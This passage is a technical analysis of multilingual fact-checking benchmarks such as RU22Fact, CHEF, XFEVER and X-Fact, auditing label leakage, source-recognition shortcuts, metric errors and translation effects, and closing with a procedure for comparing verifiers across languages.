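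They then searched the web for each claim, excluding Verify, Reuters and social media, and had Arabic speakers judge how each page related to the claim.

| Claims | Pages | Agree | Disagree | Discuss | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 219 false | 1,239 | 103 | 82 | 159 | 895 |
| 203 true | 1,803 | 371 | 5 | 250 | 1,177 |

Only 82 pages disagree with a false claim, so at least 137 of the 219 false claims have no page that contradicts them. By FEVER's standard, most of those 137 would be NEI. More pages agree with the false claims than disagree with them, so a few might be labelled supported.

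A verifier that answers "refuted" only when a page contradicts the claim would label at most 285 of the 422 claims (67.5%) correctly, even if it got every true claim right. A verifier could do better by treating a lack of confirmation as a sign that a claim is false. That may be sensible for war rumours, but it is a different task from the one in FEVER.

A fine-tuned verifier could also learn to label claims with more evidence text as true, because the search found 8.9 pages per true claim and 5.7 per false one.

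For RU22Fact, Zeng and colleagues collected claims about the war in Ukraine from ten fact-checking sites and six news sites. They converted the fact-checkers' 46 ratings into the three labels by hand and assumed that every headline from the news sites was supported.

| Language | From news sites | From fact-checking sites |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4,629 (CNN, BBC) | 4,063 |
| Chinese | 939 (People's Daily, Xinhua) | 573 |
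| Russian | 2,000 (TASS) | 317 |
| Ukrainian | 2,430 (Ukrainska Pravda) | 1,082 |
| Total | 9,998 | 6,035 |

Of the dataset's 10,081 supported claims, 9,998 are news headlines, so at most 83 came from fact-checkers. TASS, the Russian state news agency, supplies 86% of the Russian claims. If TASS and Ukrainska Pravda gave opposite accounts of the same battle, both headlines would be labelled supported.

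The published claim totals for Russian and Ukrainian are wrong. Zeng and colleagues give 3,399 Russian and 2,430 Ukrainian claims, but both the splits and the website counts add up to 2,317 Russian and 3,512 Ukrainian. Kumar and colleagues correct the Ukrainian figure but repeat the Russian one, which is nearly 50% too high.

The evidence can reveal the label too. Zeng and colleagues had a chatbot with web access search for news on each claim and summarise what it found. They told it not to verify the claim, but it sometimes did. For the claim that a million Ukrainian soldiers had been "wiped out", one reply included PolitiFact's verdict that the claim was false.

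Control experiments suggest that the classifier hardly needed to compare the claim with the evidence. Macro-F1 was 57.9% with only the claim, 59.7% with only the evidence, 57.4% with the claim and randomly chosen evidence, and 60.6% with the claim and its own evidence.

### Scoring well by recognising the source

A verifier can infer a claim's source from its style. TASS headlines are short and formulaic, while many fact-checked claims began as Facebook posts. RU22Fact contains thousands of agency-style sentences labelled "supported", so a verifier fine-tuned on it can learn to give that label to any claim that reads like a headline. This shortcut also works on the test claims, which come from the same 16 websites. It would fail on false claims written in the style of a news agency, as some real disinformation is.

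The table shows how well a rule would do using only the website each claim came from. The rule labels claims from news sites "supported" and claims from fact-checking sites "refuted".

| Dataset | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unified-FC | 100% | 100% |
| RU22Fact, all languages | 91.4% | 62.2% |
| RU22Fact, Russian and Ukrainian | at least 98.6% | at least 98.0% |
| CHEF test set | about 59% | about 49% |

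The RU22Fact rule has a lower macro-F1 because it never answers NEI. It still does slightly better than the fine-tuned classifier with evidence, at 60.6%, and on the test split alone it would score about 64%. This doesn't prove that the classifier relied on the source, but its score isn't evidence that it verified the claims.

The CHEF figures assume that annotators labelled every China News claim as supported and that the test set has the same mix of websites as the full dataset. They are close to the 54.5% accuracy and 52.5% macro-F1 that the BERT classifier reached without evidence. BERT had to infer the source from rewritten text, so it must also have used other clues, such as topic.

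DanFEVER and FEVER largely avoid the problem because their claims for all three labels came from the same encyclopedias and annotators. Merging datasets can reintroduce it even when each source dataset is sound, as happened with the refuted and NEI claims in the benchmark from *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*.

The best test is to score the verifier on supported and refuted claims from the same kind of website. CHEF has enough data for this, since at least about 800 of its supported claims came from fact-checkers. RU22Fact has 83 such claims, so a recall near 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Unified-FC has none, so it can't be used for this test, even with reweighting.

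When a within-source test is impossible, an evaluator can train a classifier to predict the website from the claim. If the classifier succeeds easily, the label is almost as easy to predict. It also helps to hold out a whole site. For example, a verifier trained without TASS headlines can be tested on them, a style it has not seen, although it may still treat them as ordinary news. The evaluator should also remove RU22Fact's "claimant" field, since an entry such as "Facebook posts" shows that the claim was fact-checked.

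### Auditing the non-English results of one study

Strong and colleagues also ran the three proof-building systems and the direct prompt from the previous section on the non-English datasets (QA-NatVer only on the Danish one). For comparison, their table lists a "full supervision" score for each dataset, meant to be the best known result of a system trained on the same data. Each cell below gives accuracy, then what the study calls macro-F1.

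| System | Danish | Chinese | Arabic | Russian and Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 6,407 | 703 | 422 | 581 |
| Zero-NatVer | 62.6 / 53.9 | 53.2 / 47.9 | 57.4 / 57.2 | 86.6 / 79.9 |
| Direct prompt | 61.7 / 52.8 | 24.0 / 19.5 | 64.0 / 62.4 | 88.0 / 84.4 |
| ProoFVer, trained on FEVER | 55.2 / 36.1 | 37.7 / 20.2 | 48.0 / 39.7 | 81.7 / 51.8 |
| QA-NatVer, trained on FEVER | 68.4 / 63.6 | – | – | – |
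| "Full supervision" | – / 90.2 | – / 67.6 | 91.0 / 89.9 | – / 60.6 |

In the last column, the untrained Zero-NatVer scores 19 points higher than the fully supervised reference, but the two scores measure different things. The reference's 60.6% is the macro-F1 of a fine-tuned multilingual BERT on RU22Fact's full test set, which has three labels, four languages and 3,216 claims. Zero-NatVer's score covers two labels and two languages from the development set.

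Zeng and colleagues do not report the F1 for each label, so the supervised classifier's reference score cannot be converted to a two-label score. Its average F1 over the other two labels would be 90.8% if its F1 on NEI were zero, and 40.8% if its F1 on NEI were perfect. Zero-NatVer could therefore be well ahead of the supervised classifier or well behind it.

Kumar and colleagues have since reported a macro-F1 of about 90% on the full RU22Fact test set, but their system retrieves its evidence from the web page the claim came from. For a fact-checked claim, that page is normally the fact-check itself, including the verdict, and for a headline it is the article under the headline. The result is useful for comparing ways of cutting a page into passages, which was their purpose, but it is weak evidence of how well the system would check a new claim.

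The Danish reference score has different problems. It is a weighted F1, not a macro-F1, and the confusion matrix for the same verifier, shown in the section on two labels, implies only 84.9%. The score also depends on random evidence for the NEI claims. Strong and colleagues instead used search results, which resemble the claim and may even prove or disprove it.

The confusion matrix allows a rough correction. The Danish verifier labelled 4,322 of the 5,280 supported and refuted claims correctly. If it kept those answers, its accuracy would be 67.5% if it missed every NEI claim with search evidence and 85.0% if it recognised them all. Zero-NatVer, at 62.6%, is therefore about 5 to 22 points behind, compared with the 36 points suggested by the two printed F1 figures. QA-NatVer may be level with the Danish verifier if the Danish verifier's accuracy is near 67.5%.

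The Chinese reference of 67.6% is listed as a macro-F1, but *CHEF* reports it as the micro-F1 of one system on the test set. That system, which retrieved its own evidence, had a macro-F1 of 64.8%. Strong and colleagues don't say which of CHEF's kinds of evidence they used. If they used the annotators' sentences, the fair reference is the 78.5% macro-F1 that the best baseline reached with those sentences.

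They also tested on CHEF's development set, which they say has 703 claims, while *CHEF* reports 999. They don't explain the difference or give the label mix of the 703. The set may be far from balanced, and leaving out almost a third of the claims could easily move three-label accuracy by several points. The direct prompt got 169 of the 703 right (24.0%), while answering "supported" every time would have scored 33.3% on the balanced 999. The same prompt reached 64.0% in Arabic, so the low Chinese score is more likely due to a fault in the run, or a tendency to answer NEI, than to Llama's lack of Chinese.

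The Arabic reference of 91.0% accuracy is the hardest to interpret, because the table does not list the system that produced it. To get 91% of the 422 claims right, a system must label at least 181 of the 219 false ones correctly. At most 82 of those have a page that contradicts them, so the system must have labelled about 100 false claims correctly on some other basis, such as a lack of confirming pages or the wording of the claim. Strong and colleagues joined all the pages for each claim and called the result gold evidence, but 68% of the pages are unrelated to their claims. The direct prompt's 64.0% looks rather good against the 67.5% limit for a verifier that labels a claim false only when a page contradicts it.

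### One accuracy with two explanations

ProoFVer's 81.7% accuracy on the Russian and Ukrainian claims is hard to reconcile with its 51.8% macro-F1. ProoFVer may have labelled nearly every claim as supported, or the macro-F1 may include a zero for the absent NEI label, a problem described in the section on uneven labels.

The other two systems' scores help to narrow this down. An average of three labels that includes a zero cannot exceed 66.7%, so the 79.9% and 84.4% must be averages over two labels. If a system never answers NEI, every mistake counts once against each label, and the macro-F1 is:

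macro-F1 = ½ × [2*R* / (2*R* + *E*) + 2*S* / (2*S* + *E*)]

where *R* and *S* are the numbers of refuted and supported claims it got right and *E* is the number of errors. The direct prompt had 511 correct answers and 70 errors. Only *R* = 117 and *S* = 394 give the printed 84.41%. (Swapping the two numbers gives the same score, but supported claims are the majority.) For Zero-NatVer, with 503 correct answers and 78 errors, *R* = 84 gives the printed 79.89%.

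The direct prompt and Zero-NatVer differ by only 1.4 points in accuracy, but the direct prompt found 84% of the refuted claims and Zero-NatVer found 60%. About 139 of the 581 claims are refuted if the share is 24%, as in the full data.

By the formula, ProoFVer's correct "refuted" answers make up only 1.5% of the claims. Its errors make up 18.3%, so at most 19.8% of the claims can be refuted, and always answering "supported" would score at least 80.2%, against ProoFVer's 81.7%. On this reading, ProoFVer learned almost nothing that transfers to Russian and Ukrainian. Its scores elsewhere fit this. In Chinese, for instance, its macro-F1 is 20.2%, and always giving an answer that is right 38% of the time would produce about 18%.

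The label counts suggest the opposite. The direct prompt found 117 refuted claims, so at least 20.1% of the set is refuted, and the website counts suggest about 24%. A share of 19.8% or less is therefore too low for the same 581 claims. If the 51.8% includes a zero for NEI, the average over the two labels that occur in the set is 77.7%, which is compatible with 24% refuted. ProoFVer would then be about two points behind Zero-NatVer on macro-F1, not 28.

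Neither argument is conclusive, because ProoFVer may not have been tested on the same claims. Its accuracies don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 703, 422 or 581, while those of the two Llama systems always do. Perhaps ProoFVer failed on some inputs, or its scores are averages over several runs. Given the Chinese result, guessing seems slightly more likely to me than an averaging error, but I wouldn't use the 51.8% in a comparison until someone has counted the labels in the released development file and the NEI answers in ProoFVer's output.

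### Newer and larger datasets

Two newer Chinese datasets avoid some of these problems. *CFEVER* (2024) applies FEVER's method to Chinese Wikipedia. University workers altered sentences to make 30,012 claims, three times as many as in CHEF, and gave each one of FEVER's three labels. Agreement among five annotators on a sample of about 1,900 claims was 0.79 (Fleiss's kappa), compared with 0.74 for CHEF and 0.68 for FEVER. The claims all come from one encyclopedia, so a system cannot recognise which news site a claim came from. CFEVER has evidence only for supported and refuted claims, so evaluators still have to supply text for the NEI claims and should report how they did so.

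*TrendFact* contains 7,643 Chinese claims, mostly from platforms that track trending topics. It has the usual three labels, gold evidence and a searchable library of 366,634 pieces of evidence. It covers the same five subjects as CHEF (health, science, society, politics and culture), so an evaluator could train a verifier on one dataset and test it on the other, subject by subject. They should first count the labels for each platform, since some claims came from elsewhere.

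A larger Arabic dataset, published by Jude Khouja in 2020, has 4,547 claims made by altering sentences from Arabic news, but it has no evidence. X-Fact, the dataset of fact-checked claims in 25 languages, has 2,090 Arabic claims, about five times as many as Unified-FC. Kumar and colleagues count 1,567 for training, 209 for development and 314 for testing. All 314 test claims come from websites that also appear in the training data, and X-Fact's test set of new websites has no Arabic claims, so a high Arabic score could again come from recognizing the source.

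X-Fact's 442 Russian claims are all in the test set for languages that do not appear in training. A verifier therefore cannot learn patterns specific to a Russian website from X-Fact's training data, but X-Fact also cannot provide an in-domain score for Russian. With 442 claims, the margin of error is nearly five points for an accuracy around 50%. X-Fact uses seven labels, so comparing these claims with RU22Fact's also requires deciding where "mostly true" and "partly true" belong.

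## Measuring the effect of language itself

A verifier that scores 80% on English data and 70% on Arabic data may be worse at Arabic, or the Arabic data may be harder, have a different label mix or come from a different kind of website. Researchers have used three designs to separate these explanations, but none does so completely.

| Design | What stays the same | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
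| Translate one dataset into several languages | Claims, evidence and labels | Translation errors, and whether the claims resemble what speakers of the language say |
| Collect claims in many languages by one method | Method of collection and list of labels | Websites, topics and label mix, which differ by language |
| Test several models on native data in one language | Claims, evidence and labels | How the same models would do on comparable data in another language |

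Most of the models in these studies are small or several years old, so their scores are useful for comparing designs but don't show how well current systems perform.

### One set of claims in six languages

For *XFEVER*, Chang, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023) used DeepL to translate FEVER claims, each with one sentence of evidence, into Spanish, French, Indonesian, Japanese and Chinese. The test set has the same 11,710 claim-evidence pairs in every language. Each translated pair keeps its English label, so the label mix is also the same.

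They trained verifiers in two ways. In the zero-shot setting, the model learns only from English pairs in the same dataset, so only the test language is new. In the translate-train setting, it learns from the English pairs and their machine translations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Training data | English | Spanish | French | Indonesian | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
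| RoBERTa-large (English model) | English | 90.1 | 79.2 | 72.2 | 54.3 | 39.0 | 37.5 |
| mBERT | English | 87.9 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 82.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| XLM-R-large | English | 89.5 | 87.3 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 82.0 | 83.1 |
| mBERT | All six | 88.1 | 86.8 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| XLM-R-large | All six | 89.7 | 88.7 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 88.0 |

RoBERTa shows no useful learning in Chinese when compared with always answering "refuted", which would score 37.2%. XLM-R, whose pretraining covered all six languages, scores 6.4 points lower in Chinese than in English and 7.5 points lower in Japanese. Training on translated data reduces both gaps to less than two points.

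Even the remaining 1.7-point gap in Chinese is too large to come from the choice of test claims. Because every claim appears in both languages, McNemar's test can compare a model's errors in English with its errors in Chinese. XLM-R makes about 1,206 errors in English and 1,405 in Chinese. If it never misclassified the same claim in both languages, the z-score would be 199 / √2,611 = 3.9, and any shared errors would raise it. The test does not account for variation between training runs.

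The gap still includes the effect of translation errors. In one published example, the Japanese and Chinese translations of an English sentence both changed a man's "vlogs" to blogs. The translated sentence would no longer support a claim that he makes videos, but the claim's label would not change.

Let *L* be the accuracy that a verifier loses because a text is not in English, and *T* the accuracy it loses because a translator damaged the text. XFEVER measures their sum:

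English score − score on the translation = *L* + *T*

An evaluator who starts from claims written in Japanese and translates them into English measures the difference:

score on the English translation − Japanese score = *L* − *T*

Translating out of English therefore overstates the effect of language, and translating into English understates it. If translation lowers scores by about the same amount in both directions, the average of the two gaps is the effect of language, *L*, and half the difference between them is the effect of translation, *T*. With gaps of 9 and 3 points, *L* would be 6 points and *T* would be 3.

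To estimate how much machine translation affected accuracy, Chang and colleagues had professionals translate 600 of the test pairs, 200 per label. Averaged over the five languages, accuracy on the human and machine translations differed by only 0.3 to 0.7 points, depending on the model, which they attributed to the accuracy of DeepL's translations. But rises in some languages cancelled falls in others. For a single model and language, the typical difference was 1.2 points and the largest was 2.9.

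The largest differences were in Japanese, where both models trained only on English did better on the human translations, mBERT by 2.9 points and XLM-R by 2.4. If the XLM-R figure is right, bad translations explain about a third of its Japanese gap. With 600 pairs, though, each score has a margin of error of nearly three points.

Language also affects how reliable a verifier's confidence is. Chang and colleagues measured the average gap between the probability a model gives its answer and how often it is right. For XLM-R trained on English, the gap was 8.8 points in English and 15.1 in Japanese. If a human checks only the answers below a confidence threshold chosen on English data, too many Japanese errors could get through. Training on all six languages reduced both gaps to about 6 points. Training on each English example together with its translation, and penalizing differences between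 the two predictions, reduced them to about 3 points and changed accuracy by at most one point.

XFEVER can show that a verifier is less accurate on Japanese text than on English text. Its claims are about subjects from English Wikipedia, so it cannot show how well the verifier would check a rumour circulating in Japan. It also supplies the evidence, so it does not test how well a system searches Japanese sources.

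### One collection in 25 languages

Gupta and Srikumar (2021) avoided translation in *X-FACT* by collecting real claims from fact-checking websites and mapping each site's ratings to seven shared labels. They dropped 54 sites where one label covered more than 80% of the claims. One test set has claims from websites that are also in the training data, another has new websites in languages from the training data, and the last has new languages.

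Language and website are almost impossible to separate in this collection, because 19 of the 25 languages each come from a single site. The Russian claims come from a fact-checker in Kazakhstan, and the French ones from the French edition of Africa Check. A verifier may do badly on these claims because it lacks information about Kazakh or West African news, even if it handles Russian and French well.

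Gupta and Srikumar's best macro-F1 scores with mBERT were 41.9% on known sources, 16.2% on new sources and 16.7% on new languages. Later papers quote these scores as one baseline, but each came from a different model. The model that scored best on known sources received the claim with search snippets and metadata, including the name of the website, and scored only 15.4% on new sources and 16.0% on new languages. The best model on new sources received only the claim, and the best on new languages received the claim and its metadata.

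Evidence made little difference on known sources. The score was 38.2% with the claim alone, 38.9% with snippets and 37.5% with random snippets. In a check of 100 Hindi claims, only 45% of the snippets contained enough information to decide the claim. Differences between languages in these baselines are therefore mostly differences in how well a claim's wording predicts its label.

The 2021 scores also appear to be averaged over one label too many. From the label counts that Kumar and colleagues published, always answering "false" should give a seven-label macro-F1 of 7.9% on known sources and 8.7% on new languages. Gupta and Srikumar report majority baselines of 6.9% and 7.6%, exactly what averaging over eight labels gives. Their baseline for new sources, where only five labels occur, matches an average over six.

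If all the averages include an extra label that no claim has, the 41.9% should be about 47.9%. Guessing by label frequency would score about 16.7% on new sources, so none of the 2021 models beat guessing there. They did slightly better on new languages, where guessing would score 12.5%.

### Separating new languages from new sources

The claims in new languages also come from new websites, so the drop in score from known websites reflects both changes. The fair comparison is with the test set of claims in known languages from new websites. The scores below are macro-F1 in percent.

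| System | Known sources | New sources | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, fully fine-tuned | 57.7 | 47.6 | 43.2 |
| XLM-R, only the final layer trained | 51.4 | 40.8 | 41.3 |
| mT5 | 47.6 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Llama with passages from full web pages | 67 | 41 | 30 |
| The same Llama system, with everything translated into English | 65 | 41 | 36 |

The first three rows are from Shcharbakova and colleagues, and the last two are from Kumar and colleagues. The fully fine-tuned XLM-R scores 14.5 points lower on new languages than on known sources, but it already scores 10.1 points lower when only the source websites are new. Language therefore accounts for at most about four points, and even that is uncertain because the set of new sources lacks two of the seven labels, while the set of new languages has them all.

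The translation rows come closer to isolating the effect of language, because the original and translated versions have the same claims and labels. Kumar and colleagues translated all claims and web pages into English before training and testing. Scores on known and new sources hardly changed, but on new languages Llama rose from 30% to 36%, Gemma from 24% to 37% and Mistral from 27% to 37%. This suggests that models lose 6 to 13 points on languages missing from the training data. However, the researchers also changed the model that searches for passages, so part of the gain may come from better search.

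None of these Llama scores measures verification alone, because the web pages include fact-checkers' articles with their conclusions. A Hindi passage that Kumar and colleagues give as a good example includes the debunking article's headline, investigation and verdict. An English translation may simply make the verdict easier to find.

### Small classifiers and larger language models on X-Fact

Qwen 2.5, the best language model that Shcharbakova and colleagues tested, had a macro-F1 of 16.9%, against 57.7% for XLM-R, despite having about 25 times as many parameters as XLM-R. It did best without evidence. Adding evidence raised its accuracy by 10 points but lowered its macro-F1 by one point, which fits the bias towards frequent labels described in the section on uneven labels.

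The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. They fine-tuned all of XLM-R but trained the language models with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. They point out that XLM-R still reached 51.4% when they trained only its final layer.

That answers the objection about the number of trained weights, but Kumar and colleagues' results make a general weakness of large models less likely. Like Shcharbakova and colleagues, they trained Llama with LoRA on X-Fact's search snippets, but they got 40% on known sources rather than 14.3%. Mistral reached 46%. These scores are still below XLM-R's, but most of the 41-point gap must come from how the researchers trained the language models.

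The training sample may be the reason. *Cross-Lingual Fact Verification* (Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, 2025), a second paper on the same three language models, describes a random training sample balanced across languages and labels. The rarest label has only 357 of the 19,079 training claims, so a balanced sample without repeats could hold at most about 2,500 claims.

This second paper breaks the scores down by language. Fine-tuned Qwen had a macro-F1 of 34% in Norwegian, which was not in its training data, and about 31% in Polish and Indonesian. All three models stayed below 13% in Arabic, Georgian, Bengali, Gujarati, Punjabi and Marathi. Scores were generally higher in languages written in Latin script. The amount of text available in a language was a poor predictor of scores, which were higher in Indonesian than in German and Spanish. Official support by the model's developer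 was a better predictor.

Some of the low scores come from models failing to answer in the right format. The prompt asked for an English label, but the models often replied in the language of the claim, in a third language, or not at all. The table shows the minimum share of unusable answers from the fine-tuned models, calculated from the paper's failure counts and the number of test claims in each language.

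| Language | Claims | Mistral Nemo | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punjabi | 105 | 74% | 26% |
| Tamil | 221 | 72% | 38% |
| Bengali | 568 | 57% | 31% |
| Arabic | 314 | 55% | 0% |
| Hindi | 170 | 53% | 0% |
| Georgian | 307 | 52% | 46% |

Mistral could not have scored above 45% accuracy in Arabic, however well it judged the claims. Some of its Arabic answers may have been correct verdicts in the wrong language. A short translation table would recover them, so they should not count as evidence that the model cannot verify Arabic claims. Answer format does not fully explain the low Arabic scores, because Qwen scored below 13% in Arabic with only 15 unusable answers across both test sets.

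The effect of script is just as hard to isolate. Shcharbakova and colleagues note that language models split non-Latin text into tokens less efficiently, and that they cannot separate this from a difficulty with the script itself with their data. The Gujarati, Marathi and Punjabi claims all come from editions of one Indian fact-checker, Newschecker, so their low scores may also be partly due to that site's claims and ratings.

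Comparing Newschecker's four language editions would also help test the effect of language, because it would hold the publisher and probably the rating scale constant. X-Fact has 381 claims from the Hindi edition, but the samples are small. With 87 Marathi claims, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of more than 10 points.

### Native claims in one language

Zhang and colleagues compared different verifiers on one dataset, CHEF, which contains real claims in Chinese. They wanted to find out whether a Chinese fact-checker needs a Chinese model or can translate everything into English. The reported accuracies are for verifiers given the annotators' evidence.

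| Verifier | Language of training data | Language of test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, after Google Translate | English | English | 66.8% |
| DeBERTa, after translation by GPT-4 | English | English | 68.0% |
| mDeBERTa (multilingual) | English | Chinese | 60.3% |
| mDeBERTa (multilingual) | Chinese | Chinese | 79.9% |
| Chinese DeBERTa | Chinese | Chinese | 81.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, five examples in the prompt | – | Chinese | 73.7% |

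The two mDeBERTa rows are the cleanest comparison because the model, claims and labels are the same, and the English training data is a translation of CHEF's own. Training in English instead of Chinese lowers the score by 19.6 points, about three times XLM-R's loss between English and Chinese on XFEVER. CHEF's natural claims are probably harder to translate than FEVER's short sentences. A verifier trained on the translation may also miss Chinese phrases that go with a particular label, such as those discussed in the previous section.

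The translation pipelines trail Chinese DeBERTa by more than 13 points, partly because translation loses meaning. In one supported claim, two primary school pupils in Guangdong received a promotion, but the translation said they "raised eyebrows", and ChatGPT called the claim refuted. Cultural knowledge also matters, as when ChatGPT accepted a refuted claim that radiation from China's high-speed trains causes infertility. If the researchers trained the English verifier on English fact-checking data rather than translated CHEF, the gap also includes the ordinary loss from transfer between datasets.

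Zhang and colleagues also ran the pipeline with GPT-4 translations on the 1,000 pairs from the previous section, 250 original and 750 altered. It scored 52.1%, barely above guessing, while the multilingual model scored 60.6% and the Chinese model 65.0%. The advantage of training on Chinese therefore does not come only from learning which words go with which label.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that fact-checking needs language-specific models, but their results support the need for Chinese training data much more strongly than the need for a Chinese-only model. With gold evidence, Chinese DeBERTa beats mDeBERTa by 1.6 points, or about 16 of 999 claims. That difference would be significant under McNemar's test only if there were fewer than 67 claims that one model got right and the other got wrong. Each model makes around 200 errors, so there are probably more such claims than that. The lead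 grows to between 2.6 and 4.6 points when a search system supplies the evidence.

A design like this measures how much a model gains from training in Chinese, but it cannot show that Chinese is harder for a verifier than English, because CHEF has no English counterpart made from equivalent claims originally written in English.

### The same facts in native text

A newer resource, *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026), keeps the facts constant without translation. It links 1.7 billion statements in Wikidata, a public database of facts, to passages in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. Nearly a third of the distinct facts have passages in at least two languages, so an evaluator could test a verifier on the same fact using, for example, text that people wrote independently in Danish and Arabic.

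The links are less reliable in some languages than in others. Reviewers checked 4,200 of them and found 93.8% correct in the best-resourced group of languages and 88.3% in the least-resourced. On a test built directly from the links, a perfect verifier would score about 5.5 points lower in the least-resourced group.

The matching program also missed 17% of the evidence in the first group and 36% in the second. Labelling every fact without a matched passage as NEI would therefore create more wrong labels in the smaller languages. Dates were especially hard to match because writers express them in many ways.

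### When a language has only one label

In some multilingual collections, a claim's language nearly determines its label. *M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) contains claims about images in ten languages from 22 fact-checking organisations. Most of the true claims are in English and Portuguese, while some other languages, including Arabic, have only false ones. This is because many fact-checkers outside the English-speaking world never publish articles about true claims. One of the two Arabic sources is Verify, which also supplied the false claims in Unified-FC.

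A verifier that recognises 90% of false claims and 50% of true ones would be 90% accurate in Arabic but 78% accurate in a language where 30% of the claims are true, solely because the label mix differs. A fine-tuned verifier could also learn to label every Arabic claim false.

Geng and colleagues warn against training on this version. For evaluation, they made a balanced version by having GPT-4o write true captions from the image's real date, place, people and event. These captions replaced the false claim in half of the cases where GPT-4o could write a true caption, so every language has both labels.

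The replacements give models a different clue to the label, because they are longer than the real claims (109 characters on average, against 77) and contain more names. Geng and colleagues compared the balanced and original versions in English, found F1 differences of at most three points for two models, and concluded that the clue does not distort evaluation. This is less reassuring for Arabic, where every true claim is synthetic, than for English, where some true claims came from fact-checkers.

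In their language breakdown of the balanced version, the effect of language also depended heavily on the model. The commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, did about as well on the multilingual claims as on the English ones, while two of the three open models did much worse on the multilingual claims. Telugu was the easiest language overall, even though several of the others have far more text online.

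*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) uses 190 claims each in English, German, Greek and Romanian from EuroVerdict, a collection of fact-checked claims in eight European languages. None of the claims in these four languages is supported. The study reports the accuracy of two small language models that were given the fact-checkers' articles after another model had removed the sentences that gave the verdict.

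| Language | Refuted claims | Other claims | Always answering "refuted" | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 181 | 9 | 95.3% | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 109 | 81 | 57.4% | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 161 | 29 | 84.7% | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Romanian | 171 | 19 | 90.0% | 17.9% | 34.2% |

According to the paper, the accuracy covers only the refuted claims and counts an answer as correct only if it is "refuted". That would make it the recall of the "refuted" label, so a model could reach 100% by calling every claim refuted.

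The reported accuracies do not fit that description. Each one quoted in the text corresponds to a whole number of claims out of 190. Llama's 70.5% in German is 134 claims, but only 109 German claims are refuted. Either the study scored all the labels, or it counted every "refuted" answer as correct, including at least 25 given to claims with another label. If it scored all the labels, Llama does better than the constant answer in German and worse in English, although its accuracy is higher in English.

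The author anticipates the objection that label imbalance, rather than the models' ability to check facts, drives the scores. The author responds that the study compares relative changes across languages and kinds of damaged evidence, that language-model judges also grade the reasoning, and that accuracy fell consistently across all label categories.

The first point helps with damaged evidence, because each comparison there uses the same claims. Llama's English accuracy fell from 80.0% to 16.8% when a program altered the most relevant sentences, but part of that fall may be correct behaviour, since a verifier that follows altered evidence ought to change its answer. The first point does not help with comparing languages, because each language has different claims and a different label mix.

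The judges' scores fall along with accuracy, from 19.0 out of 25 in English to 13.5 in Romanian, but the author notes that the judges may be less consistent in languages with less training text. The judges are also scoring answers to different claims in each language.

The study's best evidence of a language effect comes from testing the same claims before and after translation into English. Translating the Greek claims raised Llama's accuracy from 24.7% to 64.2%, a net gain of 75 correct answers, which would be significant under McNemar's test however many individual answers changed. Qwen gained only eight, which could easily be chance. On the Romanian claims, Llama gained 62 and Qwen 16. Llama's developers do not list Greek or Romanian among its supported languages, so the large language effect may be specific to that model.

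The study attributes the remaining 16-point gap between translated Greek and English partly to meaning lost in translation. However, the English claims are different from the Greek ones, which may also explain some of the gap.

### A procedure for comparing languages

1. Count the labels for each language, and within each language for each website. If a language lacks a label, report only the recall of the labels it has and leave it out of any macro-F1 ranking. Where one publisher works in several languages, compare its editions with each other.

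2. Report the recall of each label in each language, with its margin, and list unusable answers separately. Accept a correct label in any language before deciding that the verifier got the claim wrong.

3. Reweight every language to the same label mix. Suppose a verifier has recalls of 90%, 80% and 60% on supported, refuted and NEI claims in one language, where the mix is 40/30/30. In another language the recalls are 80%, 80% and 50%, and the mix is 80/15/5. The accuracies are 78.0% and 78.5%, so the second language looks slightly better. With a balanced mix they are 76.7% and 70.0%.

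4. Build a translated control set in both directions. For Danish, which neither XFEVER nor X-Fact covers, an evaluator could translate FEVER pairs into Danish and DanFEVER pairs into English, then run the same verifier on all four versions. Averaging the two gaps, as described above for *L* and *T*, gives an estimate of the language effect. If the verifier is right in only one of the two languages on 15% of the claims, about 470 pairs in each direction give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap.

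5. Have native speakers check a random sample of the translated pairs. They should first decide whether the label still holds without seeing the original, then compare the two versions for lost idioms and changed names or numbers. If 4 of 100 pairs have lost their label, the true rate is probably between 2% and 10%, and a perfect verifier would lose that many points. For native data, the same people should check whether the evidence settles the claim for a reader who knows the country, since a missing piece of local knowledge can make a sound label look wrong.
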